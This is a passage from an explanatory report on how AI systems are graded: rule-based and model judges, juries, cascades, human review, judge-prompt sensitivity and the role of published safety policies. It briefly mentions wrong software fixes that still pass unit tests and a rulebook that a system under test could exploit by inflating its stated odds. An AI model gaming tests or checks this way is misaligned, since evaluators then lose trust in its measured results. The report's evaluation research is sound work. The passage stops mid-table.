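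A rule-based judge's measured error rate depends on the judge it is compared with. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule accepted only 22.2% of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had marked correct. Model judges tend to accept wrong answers, so Gemini's errors probably account for some of that gap.

Some errors are bugs. A checker in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) misclassified the line that opens a code block as a short title. After the fix, 18 of the 19 audited checkers matched human labels exactly, on 15 to 31 examples each. The remaining checker, which tested for at least two named sources, wrongly failed 3 of 15 answers.

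A strict rule can distort a comparison even when it is applied to every system. In an invented example, systems A and B each solve 80% of the problems. The rule accepts 98% of A's correct answers but only 88% of B's, because B writes fractions where the answer key has decimals. A scores 78.4% and B scores 70.4%, a gap that comes entirely from formatting.

Rules that test only part of what matters make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. *FinVerBench* (2026) used financial statements with planted errors to test a program that checks 15 accounting relationships. The program raised no false alarms, but it found only 52.8% of the errors. It caught every mismatch between linked statements, but only 14.2% of the year-over-year errors. The size of an error made little difference, since the program either checks a relationship or ignores it. Unit tests have the same weakness. Gupta and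 Joshi cite an audit in which, for 28.5% of sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a software fix that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score. It advises them to treat automated grading as a design decision that needs its own justification.

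### Five ways to combine judges

| Hybrid | Procedure | What a report must state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split score | Rules mark what a program can check, and a model marks the rest | Criteria and weight for each part, any veto, the text each part sees |
| Adjustable rule | A rule or rubric proposes a verdict, and a judge may change it | Limits on changes, how often the judge made them, how many verdicts change on a re-run |
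| Jury | Several models judge the same item | Members, voting or averaging rule, ties, abstentions, each member's own results |
| Cascade | A cheap judge decides clear cases and passes doubtful ones on | Order of the judges, confidence threshold, data used to set it, share passed on |
| Human review | People check a sample of automatic verdicts | How the organisation drew the sample, what reviewers saw, whether their verdicts replace the automatic ones |

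The order of the judges and whether any has a veto can matter as much as the quality of each judge. Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a rule-based judge and a model judge on MATH-500, a set of math problems. The last two rows below are calculated from those rates, assuming the two judges wrongly reject answers independently of each other.

| Procedure | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
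| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 10.4% | 0% |
| Model alone | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| Model reconsiders what the rule rejects | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Rule and model must both accept | 24.9% | 0% |

The description "we combined a rule with a model" could fit either of the last two procedures, even though one accepts a third of wrong answers and the other rejects a quarter of correct ones.

A report should also state what input each part of the judge receives. *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, separately checks the changes to a database, the agent's final reply and whether the agent followed instructions. In a human audit, the check of the final reply wrongly rejected two correct answers because the agent had given them earlier in the conversation and the check covers only the final reply.

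### A judge that owns 15% of the score

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recommends using a fixed "ledger" to score everything a program can check, leaving the rest to a judge, and publishing the judge's share of the score. If the judge controls 15% of the score, changing the judge can move it by at most 15 points out of 100.

This limit doesn't protect a ranking or a pass mark, as Epstein notes. In this invented example, the total is 85% of the ledger mark plus 15% of the judge's mark:

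| | Ledger | Judge 1 | Total with judge 1 | Judge 2 | Total with judge 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 80 | 90 | 81.5 | 70 | 78.5 |
| System B | 84 | 60 | 80.4 | 64 | 81.0 |

Neither total moves by more than three points, but the winner changes. With a pass mark of 80, system A also goes from a pass to a fail. At this weight, the judge's marks could reverse a ledger lead of up to 17.6 points (15/85 of 100). If all systems earn the same ledger mark, the judge's marks determine the ranking. The report should therefore give the marks from both parts as well as the weights.

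### How much freedom should the judge have?

Epstein also tested how a judge's freedom affects its verdicts, using methods borrowed from wargame umpires. The test used 378 actions from nine scripted runs of an exercise about AI agents that broke into a company's servers. For each action, the player states the odds of success and gives arguments for and against. A rulebook converts the odds into a target for a 20-sided die (60% becomes 9) and adjusts the roll by up to three points in either direction, depending on the balance of arguments. The action succeeds if the adjusted roll reaches the target.

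Epstein kept the actions and the rolls fixed and compared four ways of setting the target:

- Rigid: the rulebook decides, like a fixed scoring rule.
- Semi-Rigid: a model starts from the rulebook and may adjust the result, like a judge with an adjustable rubric.
- Free: a model sets the target from its own view, as in holistic grading.
- Panel: four models each rule freely and the median decides, like a jury.

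In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll had a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Under the Free method, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the target at 12 and added no bonus, so the action failed on the same roll.

| Method and judge | Successes, of 378 | Outcomes that differ from the rulebook's | Outcomes that change on a re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
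| Rigid | 271 | | 0% |
| Semi-Rigid, Claude Opus 5 | 258 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Semi-Rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 279 | 18 | 6.1% |
| Free, Claude Opus 5 | 280 | 47 | 15.9% |
| Free, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 251 | 44 | 13.5% |
| Panel of four models | 279 | 40 | Not tested |

Under the Free method, rerunning the same judge changed about one outcome in seven. Replacing one model with the other changed 17.5% of outcomes, but the judges' inconsistency between runs would explain changes in 14.7% of outcomes. The remaining difference of about three percentage points is too small to confirm with nine games.

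Two judges can produce similar success rates while disagreeing on many individual answers. The panel overturned 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the success rate rose only from 71.7% to 73.8%.

The changes also affected the exercise's conclusions. One finding depended on only 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time Epstein re-ran a judge. Another depended on 190 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed in only one of the four re-runs, by one game.

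Given the same freedom under the Semi-Rigid method, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 92.9% of rulings and Opus in 16.4%, although Opus was the more consistent of the two. Publishing the instruction is therefore not enough to show how far a judge departs from its rubric.

The experiment measures consistency, not accuracy, because the exercise has no correct answers and no people judged the same actions. The most consistent method has an obvious flaw because its rulebook bases the target on the player's stated odds without checking them. Claiming 90% instead of 60% lowers the target from 9 to 3. The players followed a script and couldn't exploit this, but a system under test might.

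The percentages don't carry over to ordinary grading either. In the game, a new target changes the outcome only if the die roll falls between the old and new targets, and ordinary grading has no die. Epstein calls the transfer to AI evaluation "an argument and not a result". Epstein also founded the consultancy behind the exercise. The repeats were run six weeks after the first runs, so changes to the models may account for some of the differences. Still, measuring a judge's consistency takes only one repeat run, and the figure belongs in the report, as Epstein's proposed "adjudication statement" would require.

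### Do several models make a better judge?

The argument for juries is that a majority vote can cancel out the judges' mistakes if those mistakes are independent. Verga and colleagues popularised juries in 2024, when they found that panels of smaller models from different developers outperformed a single large judge on six datasets.

Later work suggests that the mistakes are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which a standard formula converts into a number of independent votes:

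effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, the jury is worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The jury was right on 72.0% of items, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of those items.

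The best single judge scored 71.8%, nearly the same as the jury, and beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other datasets. Majority voting also failed to beat the best member in the panels used by Han and Kim and by Ai and colleagues.

These results are consistent with the earlier paper. Kohli writes that Verga and colleagues compared their panels with the average judge, and Kohli's jury also beats the average of its members, about 67.5%. An organisation without human labels doesn't know which judge is best, so using a jury protects it against choosing a poor one. If it has labels, it can find the best judge and avoid paying for the others.

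*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether judges of different types make different mistakes. It took the typed decision model Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets, 84 in total, and checked how three inexpensive language models judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive language models repeated Jev's errors almost as often.

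Some of these shared errors may reflect doubtful human labels. Where several people rated each item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. But doubtful labels can't explain the results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 errors sampled there. The three language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent. Their median verdict did not beat the most accurate single judge on any of the study's nine datasets, and it trailed by up to 12.8 points.

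Reports should also disclose the rule for combining votes. Epstein's panel first took separate medians of its members' targets and bonuses, which could produce a combination that no member had chosen. Epstein then converted each member's ruling into a chance of success and took the median of those. The two rules gave different results on 307 of the 378 actions. Disagreement within the panel was also almost uncorrelated (0.02) with whether the panel overturned the rulebook's outcome, so it could not serve as a warning sign.

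### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A cascade accepts a cheap judge's verdict when its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise asks a more expensive fallback judge. Both judges' verdicts matter only on the cases that the cheap judge keeps, because the fallback decides the others either way:

gain over the fallback = share kept × (cheap judge's accuracy − fallback's accuracy, both on the kept cases)

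In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev issued 270 of the 406 HealthBench verdicts (about two-thirds) and passed the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev was right on 86.3% of its 270, compared with the 83.3% Gemini would have got right. Across all 406 verdicts, the cascade was therefore about two points more accurate than Gemini alone, at roughly a third of the cost.

That was the best result among the nine datasets, and its threshold was chosen on the same items used to measure accuracy. With thresholds chosen on one half of the items and tested on the other, the largest gain over the best single judge fell to 1.5 points. On six datasets the cascade did worse than that judge, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Cascades that started with the Decider also gained little, because the Decider was already the best single judge on six datasets.

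The evidence that cascades save money is more convincing. On six datasets, cascades built to match the best language-model judge cost 16 to 48% as much as that judge, and their accuracy on new items was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower. Shared errors help explain both results. If the expensive judge would repeat the cheap judge's confident mistakes, keeping them does little harm, but sending those cases on wouldn't correct them. A cascade is a good way to save money, but it needs a fallback judge that makes different mistakes to improve accuracy.

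### Human review of a sample

Human reviewers can catch errors that several models share, but only if they review independently. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), the reviewer could see the automatic labels and, for 67 of 90 records, confirmed all of them in one step. The resulting agreement of 67 out of 67 on whether the answers were correct is weak evidence, as the paper acknowledges.

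Reviewers for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) did a blind recheck of 84 cases in which an automatic judge and a human labeller had disagreed about whether an attack had broken through a model's safeguards. They sided with the judge in 18 cases, about a fifth, so some of the judge's apparent errors were the labeller's. But this design can only improve the judge's record, because it leaves out cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake. Rechecking a random sample of their agreements as well would fix this.

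The sampling method also determines what the result means. *MultiVerse* reviewed 180 instruction checks, with equal numbers of passes and fails from each of nine categories. This makes rare types of error easier to find, but it doesn't give the overall error rate, because passes and fails are not equally common in real use. *MultiVerse* relies on a separate random sample for that rate, in which reviewers found no errors among 100 instruction checks.

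## How much does the judge's prompt change the verdict?

Changing the judge's prompt can change which system wins, even if the judge model and the answers stay the same. It can also change how often the judge declares a tie and how closely its verdicts match those of people or other judges. Most measurements come from small tests, so it is clearer that these effects exist than how large they are.

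### The parts of a judge prompt

Any part of a model judge's prompt can affect the verdict, because the model receives the prompt as one continuous text and splits it into tokens. Even punctuation or a line break can change the tokens, and with them the probability of each verdict, as Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*.

| Part | Invented example | What a change can do |
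| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | "You are an experienced editor" | Shift the standard that the judge applies |
| Criteria | "Prefer the more accurate summary" | Change which quality the test measures |
| Reference answer | A worked solution | Expose errors, or make the judge too strict or too lenient |
| Layout | Order of the answers, labels, headings | Favour a position or a label |
| Reasoning | "Explain your choice, then decide" | Change the verdict, or only add text |
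| Permitted verdicts | "A, B or tie" | Turn near-equal answers into wins or ties |
| Output parsing | A program reads the last line | Lose or misread verdicts |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0 | Make repeated runs agree more often |

Parsing and sampling settings lie outside the text, but the recorded verdict depends on them too.

To test the effect of the role, Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They asked 20 times from each of three viewpoints and recorded the probability of each verdict. The average probability differed by 16 percentage points between a founder and an investor, and by 85 points between a founder and an environmental activist. Changing the criterion from likely success to writing quality moved the probability by about 13 points. All these figures come from one pair of descriptions, so they show that large shifts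 are possible but not how common they are. In safety evaluations, the criteria also include a definition of harm.

Giving the judge a reference answer doesn't always help. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had six model judges mark AI agents' plans for using software tools, with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of four qualities, such as the choice of tools. The researchers then measured how closely these marks agreed with those of a program that compared each plan with a correct one. Adding the correct plan to the prompt brought some judges closer to the program's marks, but it lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9.

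The researchers also tried a misleading reference, the correct plan for a different task. On the hardest tasks, with plans from one of the agents, Gemini's match was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference and 84.6% with none. The content of the reference made no difference there, so either the presence of a reference or the wording around it lowered the match.

Asking for reasoning first had little effect in the same study. Switching QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its match by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found that HealthBench's official grading prompt, which requires an explanation before the verdict, matched physicians' labels less well than a prompt that required only the verdict. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause.

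Instructions about marking had larger effects. In *AgentJudgeBench*, a prompt with separate instructions for each quality beat a free-form prompt by 4.8 to 6.5 points with one judge. With another judge and a weaker agent, it was 3.9 points better on easy tasks but 0.8 points worse on hard ones. Under the standard prompt, judges had to give full marks unless they saw a clear fault. When the researchers lowered this default to 0.5 in the prompt without a reference, the match on hard tasks rose by at most one point for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. A generous default can therefore make weak systems look closer to strong ones than they are.

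Parsing can fail before anyone looks at a verdict. Han and Kim had to raise the output limit for Claude Opus 5.5 from 64 to 512 tokens because its reasoning used up the limit and cut off the answer. They also dropped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from their panel after it failed a format check, but later traced the failure to the provider's batch service, which had not enforced the required format. In the main run, only 27 of 129,770 outputs remained unreadable after a retry.

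### Two prompts, two winners

A well-documented reversal of a judge's verdict comes from a comparison of two training methods. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model directly on human preferences. The established method, PPO, first builds a reward model and then trains the language model to score well on it.

Models trained with each method summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 picked the better summary. Rafailov and colleagues tried two judge prompts:

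- The simple prompt asked which summary "does a better job of summarizing the most important points" in the post.
- The concise prompt asked the same question but added "without including unimportant or irrelevant details". It also stated that a good summary is "both precise and concise".

The rest of the instructions were identical. GPT-4 had to write a one-sentence comparison and then answer A or B, and the summaries appeared in random order. Twenty-five volunteers, mainly Stanford students and recent graduates, also voted.

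The table gives win rates against PPO at its best setting for DPO, a model without preference training, and PPO with much more random output.

| Judge | DPO | No preference training | PPO, more random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |

The apparent winner changes with the prompt. DPO loses to PPO under the simple prompt but beats it under the concise prompt and with human judges. The other two systems lose to PPO in every row because their gaps to it are much larger.

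The evidence for this reversal is weak, since DPO and PPO were compared on only about 150 pairs of summaries. Each of GPT-4's win rates therefore has a margin of error of about eight points, and neither is clearly different from 50%. Even the human lead, from 272 votes, is barely large enough to rule out chance. Still, a reader who saw only one of GPT-4's two results would have reached a different conclusion about which method won, depending on which result it was.

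People and a model given the same instructions may not apply the same standard. Rafailov and colleagues report that GPT-4 with the simple prompt preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, even though the volunteers had answered exactly the question in that prompt. A different prompt brought GPT-4's win rates closer to the volunteers' in only two of the three comparisons.

In the comparison between DPO and PPO, GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of individual verdicts under the simple prompt and 67% under the concise one. The difference is small, but an organisation that chose its prompt by this figure would have picked the simple one, under which GPT-4 disagreed with people about the overall winner.

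### Separating wording from chance

Epstein's re-runs showed that a judge can change its verdicts even when its instructions stay the same. Researchers have to allow for this variation before they attribute a difference in verdicts to the prompt.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the same pair. Most of these differences came from 15 of the pairs, where the average was 23.6%. For the other 14 pairs, it was 2.9%.

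Those runs used a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to the provider's hardware and batch processing. But the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a preference for one position could explain some of those changes.

Yagubyan compared two prompt templates on ten of the questions, with 20 runs per template for each judge. The majority verdict differed between the templates in 5 of 20 cases. Taking the majority of 20 runs removes most of the random variation, and the paper's reliability estimates suggest that chance would produce only one or two such differences, so the templates probably caused the rest. With so few cases, the true rate of differing verdicts could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The paper calls the templates "semantically equivalent", but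 one also added step-by-step instructions, so they differed in more than wording.

The tests by Camuffo and colleagues came closer to pure rewording. They phrased the investor's question in five ways and measured the average probability that GPT-4o would choose a given business model:

- Replacing "likely" with "probable" made a difference of 3 points, which could be due to chance.
- Asking which model "has the greater likelihood of success" made a difference of 17 points.
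- Moving the words about the investor to the end of the question produced a result that differed from the other four by 8 to 28 points.

For comparison, the probability ranged from 0.68 to 0.92 over 100 identical calls. Averaging over 20 calls removes much of this variation, so the two larger shifts are probably real for this pair. They need not change the verdict, since the same business model is the more likely choice at both 0.68 and 0.92. A judge that samples its answer would pick the other business model in about a third of runs at 0.68 and a twelfth at 0.92, while a judge that always gives the most probable answer would return the same verdict at both.

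*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) accounts for this problem by taking the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite and subtracting the share that change on a plain repeat. By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least sensitive to rewriting. The kappa between its verdicts before and after the rewrite was only moderate, but most of the changes would have happened without the rewrite.

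Repeated runs can make a verdict more stable. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. But repetition removes only random variation, so any bias from the prompt remains.

### Ties and verdict scales

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested how the prompt affects ties. Five small open models each compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same language model and had the same content in different words. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

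The researchers used three prompts. The direct prompt asked which summary was better overall. A second prompt listed four criteria: accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-first prompt required the judge to write notes on each criterion, with supporting quotations, before giving scores or a verdict. No judge declared a tie with the direct prompt. Ties made up 71 to 84% of verdicts with the list of criteria and 82 to 94% with the evidence-first prompt.

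The results for one judge, Qwen2.5-7B, illustrate what this does to a win rate. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Prompt | Summary 1 wins | Summary 2 wins | Ties | Win rate of summary 1, tie as half a win | Win rate of summary 1, ties dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 460 | 540 | 0 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Four criteria | 168 | 104 | 728 | 53.2% | 61.8% |
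| Evidence first | 58 | 57 | 885 | 50.1% | 50.4% |

Summary 1 loses under the direct prompt and wins under the criteria prompt. The win looks large if the organisation drops ties, but it is based on 272 of 1,000 comparisons, and people could hardly tell the summaries apart.

It is unclear whether the direct prompt allowed ties. Tapwal and colleagues write that the judge could not abstain, but the prompt printed in their paper includes "Tie" among the permitted verdicts. If the judges received that prompt, offering a tie was not enough, and listing the criteria made them use it. If they received a different one, there were no ties because the judges had to pick a winner.

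The prompt's layout also changed how much labels describing each summary's source affected the verdict. When the researchers labelled summary 1 as the work of a language model and summary 2 as the work of older software, the share of verdicts favouring summary 1 under the direct prompt rose from 46–55% to 75–100%, depending on the judge. The criteria prompt produced a similar swing. With the evidence-first prompt, 83–93% of verdicts were still ties. These judges are small, older models, and stronger ones may be less affected by such labels.

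Even when a judge can declare a tie, a win may reflect very little difference in quality. Yagubyan's judges also scored every answer separately from 1 to 10. The average gap between the two answers in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges usually picked a winner in direct comparisons.

Middle verdicts cause a related problem when judges give scores. Verma and colleagues compared their judges on the original three-level scale (0, 0.5 and 1) and on a two-level scale (0 and 1).

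| Judge | Match with the program, three levels | Match with the program, two levels | Share of 0.5 verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 87.6% | 94.7% | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 95.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 94.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.8% | 96.6% | 28.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 97.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.0% | 12.2% |

GPT-OSS-20B goes from fifth place to first when the verdicts are converted to a two-level scale, and the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.03. The researchers didn't run the judges again with a two-level prompt. They converted the old verdicts and counted every 0.5 as agreement with the program, so a judge that answered 0.5 every time would get a perfect score. The new ranking therefore mostly reflects how often each judge answered 0.5. The same judges might rank differently again if a prompt made them choose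 between 0 and 1. An organisation that simplifies its scale after the test should state how it converted the middle verdicts.

### Why a clearer rubric may not bring judges closer to people

Han and Kim tested whether clarifying a rubric reduces disagreement among five model judges from three providers. They split each rubric into small criteria and had the judges apply every criterion to a set of trial items. Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the judges, then rewrote the criteria that had caused the most disagreement. It was given the judges' reasons but no human labels.

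On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert scores, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 after the editor rewrote selected criteria. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had little effect, so the choice of criteria mattered. But the judges came no closer to the experts. Kendall's tau between the judges' average scores and the experts' changed by −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

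Clarifying a rubric can make judges agree more with each other but less with experts. In an invented example, a rubric says that a summary should contain "only important information". Three of five judges think this rules out background, while two accept background that helps the reader. On a summary with helpful background, only 4 of the 10 pairs of judges agree. The rubric's editor then adds that background always counts as unimportant, and all 10 pairs agree. But if the experts accept helpful background, the number of judges who match them falls from two to none. It would have risen to five if the editor had written that helpful background is acceptable.

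Clarifying a rubric makes the judges interpret it the same way, but they agree more with people only if people share that interpretation. In this study, the original rubrics were the benchmarks' guidelines for human annotators, who had interpreted the unclear passages in their own way. Someone editing a rubric without human labels has to guess what those interpretations were.

The evidence that agreement between models can rise without better alignment with human labels comes from one dataset. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, the rewritten rubrics didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement. The result is still a good reason not to treat agreement between models as validation of a prompt. Validation needs human labels, preferably on items that weren't used to write the prompt.

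### Publishing the exact prompt and how it was chosen

Paraphrasing a judge's prompt is not enough, because small differences in wording can affect the verdict and researchers' own summaries miss some of them. The main text of *Direct Preference Optimization* describes the concise prompt as also asking which summary is more concise. The prompt printed in the appendix does not ask this, so someone who rebuilt it from the description would end up with a different judge.

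Verma and colleagues describe their prompts with and without a reference as identical except for the reference itself, but the printed versions differ in other ways. For example, only the prompt without a reference tells the judge to accept any tool that "plausibly helps answer the query". This more lenient wording could explain part of Gemini's better match without a reference. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because the paper prints both prompts in full.

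Readers also can't tell from a prompt's exact text how many other prompts the organisation tried. Camuffo and colleagues compare trying prompts until one gives the desired result to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the one that reaches statistical significance. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each prompt has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant lead for system A. With ten independent prompts, the chance that at least one shows such a lead is 1 − 0.975^10, or 22%. Prompts that judge the same answers are not independent, so random variation alone would give a probability below 22%, but some wordings also systematically favour one system.

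Rafailov and colleagues compared both prompts with human votes, then used the concise one for their main results. This choice also helped their own method, DPO. It is defensible because people favoured DPO even more strongly than GPT-4 did, and because the paper reports results for both prompts. Without the human votes and DPO's 47% win rate under the simple prompt, readers could not tell whether the concise prompt was chosen to get a better result.

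It is safer to choose the prompt on separate items and settle it before the main test. Han and Kim recorded their rubrics, judge settings and statistical tests in advance and listed every later change with its date. Evaluators can also use several prompts and report how much the results vary. For a simple choice between two answers, Camuffo and colleagues recommend running three to five paraphrases 20 times each on two models, or 120 to 200 calls per item. If that is too many for a whole test, organisations could do it on a sample. If the winner changes with the paraphrase, the report should give the result under each prompt instead of naming one overall winner.

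## Why does a safety verdict need its policy published?

The same answer can be harmless under one organisation's rules and harmful under another's, so a reader can't interpret a safety verdict without the written policy it was based on.

### One answer under two policies

In this invented example, a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can take. System A repeats the dose from the package leaflet, including the daily maximum. System B declines to give a dose and refers the user to a pharmacist. The evaluating organisation could use either of two policies:

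- Policy 1 forbids dosage advice, so any answer that states a dose is harmful.
- Policy 2 permits general information, such as the text of a leaflet, and forbids only doses tailored to a particular person.

Under policy 1, B wins. Under policy 2, neither answer is harmful, so A wins if the organisation counts an unnecessary refusal as a failure, and the systems tie if the judge looks only for harm.

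Suppose the test has 100 medication questions, and the systems behave this way on the 60 that ask for a dose. On the other 40, A wins 22 and B wins 18 under any policy.

| Policy | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate, tie as half a win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: no dosage advice | 22 | 78 | 0 | 22% |
| 2: general information allowed, unnecessary refusals lose | 82 | 18 | 0 | 82% |
| 2: general information allowed, refusals count as safe | 22 | 18 | 60 | 52% |

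Each of the three results correctly applies a defensible policy. Real policies differ in the same way. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the documentation for a widely used safety classifier, lists "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice" as unsafe, which is close to policy 1. Meta doesn't define "specialized", so a dose from a leaflet could be judged safe or unsafe. The first Llama Guard, from 2023, had six categories, none of which covered medical advice.

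### How a policy reaches each kind of judge

Human raters receive the policy as guidelines. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) had Meta's in-house experts label 13,997 prompts and responses for the first version of the model. They distinguish the taxonomy, which lists the types of risk, from the guidelines, which separate acceptable from unacceptable content within each type. Two organisations can use identical category names and still differ on what content is acceptable.

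A general model judge receives the policy in its prompt. An early example is Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, in which a language model compared pairs of answers against written principles. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) groups it with later public documents, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec, because all of them set rules for many prompts at once.

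As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, a conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and has to infer the rules the labellers followed, without being given the policy itself. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier, and a published list of categories only approximates what it has learned.

Llama Guard falls between these two types. Its developers trained it on particular categories, but these also appear in its prompt, where users can edit them. To train the model to use the categories listed in the prompt, Inan and colleagues removed the violated categories from some training prompts and changed the correct label to "safe". If the weapons category is missing, for example, instructions for making a weapon should be labelled safe unless they violate another category.

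Llama Guard 4, the current version, may not follow edits to its policy well. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) gives it a score of 0.045 on a benchmark of how closely models follow the user's own criteria, compared with 0.777 for GPT-5.4. Zentropi designed the benchmark and sells a competing model, which scored 0.766, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Llama Guard 4's default policy also exists in more than one wording. In the model card, the category for specialised advice includes answers that present dangerous activities as safe, but the longer descriptions in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* leave this out.

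The newest type of classifier reads the policy at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested it with several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger version got 46.3% of items right, compared with 32.5% for the general model it was built on. This measure is strict, because with five policies and independent errors, a model that was 86% accurate on each policy would get only 47% of items right. OpenAI also warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

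Several successors appeared in the second half of 2026:

- CoPE-B-S1, described in Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), is a decision model that answers many policy questions in one pass.
- PolicyLM returns a score from 0 to 1 for each category in the user's policy, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.
- *AdaGuard* (2026) lists the rules that an AI agent has violated. The rules' labels have no fixed meaning, so a verdict such as "violates rule 3" is useless without the policy.
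- *RePolicy* (2026) first picks the relevant policy from a library, using short descriptions, and only then reads the full text and judges. Readers need to know the library and which policy the model picked.
- *Jev-Guard* (2026) uses an editable tree of policies and records which policy each decision relied on.

### A strict and a lenient version

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* measured how much a policy's strictness affects safety verdicts. Five model judges each assessed 200 records of AI agents' actions under two policies that covered the same risks. The strict policy used phrases such as "must not" and "any violation", while the lenient one used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations".

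| Judge | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% |

Of the 516 changes in verdict, 515 went from unsafe to safe. The judges clearly used the policy, and an agent's measured safety could rise by up to 70 points without any change in its behaviour.

The effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary test. People had labelled the source dataset under both a strict and a lenient standard, and the two labels differ for only about 10% of the records. The researchers deliberately drew half of their main sample from that 10%.

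The paper's own figures cast doubt on its conclusion that judges react to real policy changes and to mere rewording "with comparable strength". Rewrites that preserved the meaning changed at most 7.6% more verdicts than plain repeats did, averaged over three types of rewrite and excluding unreadable outputs.

When the researchers moved exceptions from the individual rules to a separate section at the front of the policy, three judges changed 6.4 to 9.1% more verdicts than in a repeat run. The order wasn't meant to imply priority, but the judges may have treated it that way. Policy drafters might prevent this by stating explicitly which rule takes precedence.

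### How far safety judges disagree

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* had six model judges assess the same answers, all written by GPT-4o mini. Of the English answers, 300 were about advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring. Another 56 answered requests about violence, crime and similar harms. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in brackets.

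| Question for the judge | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
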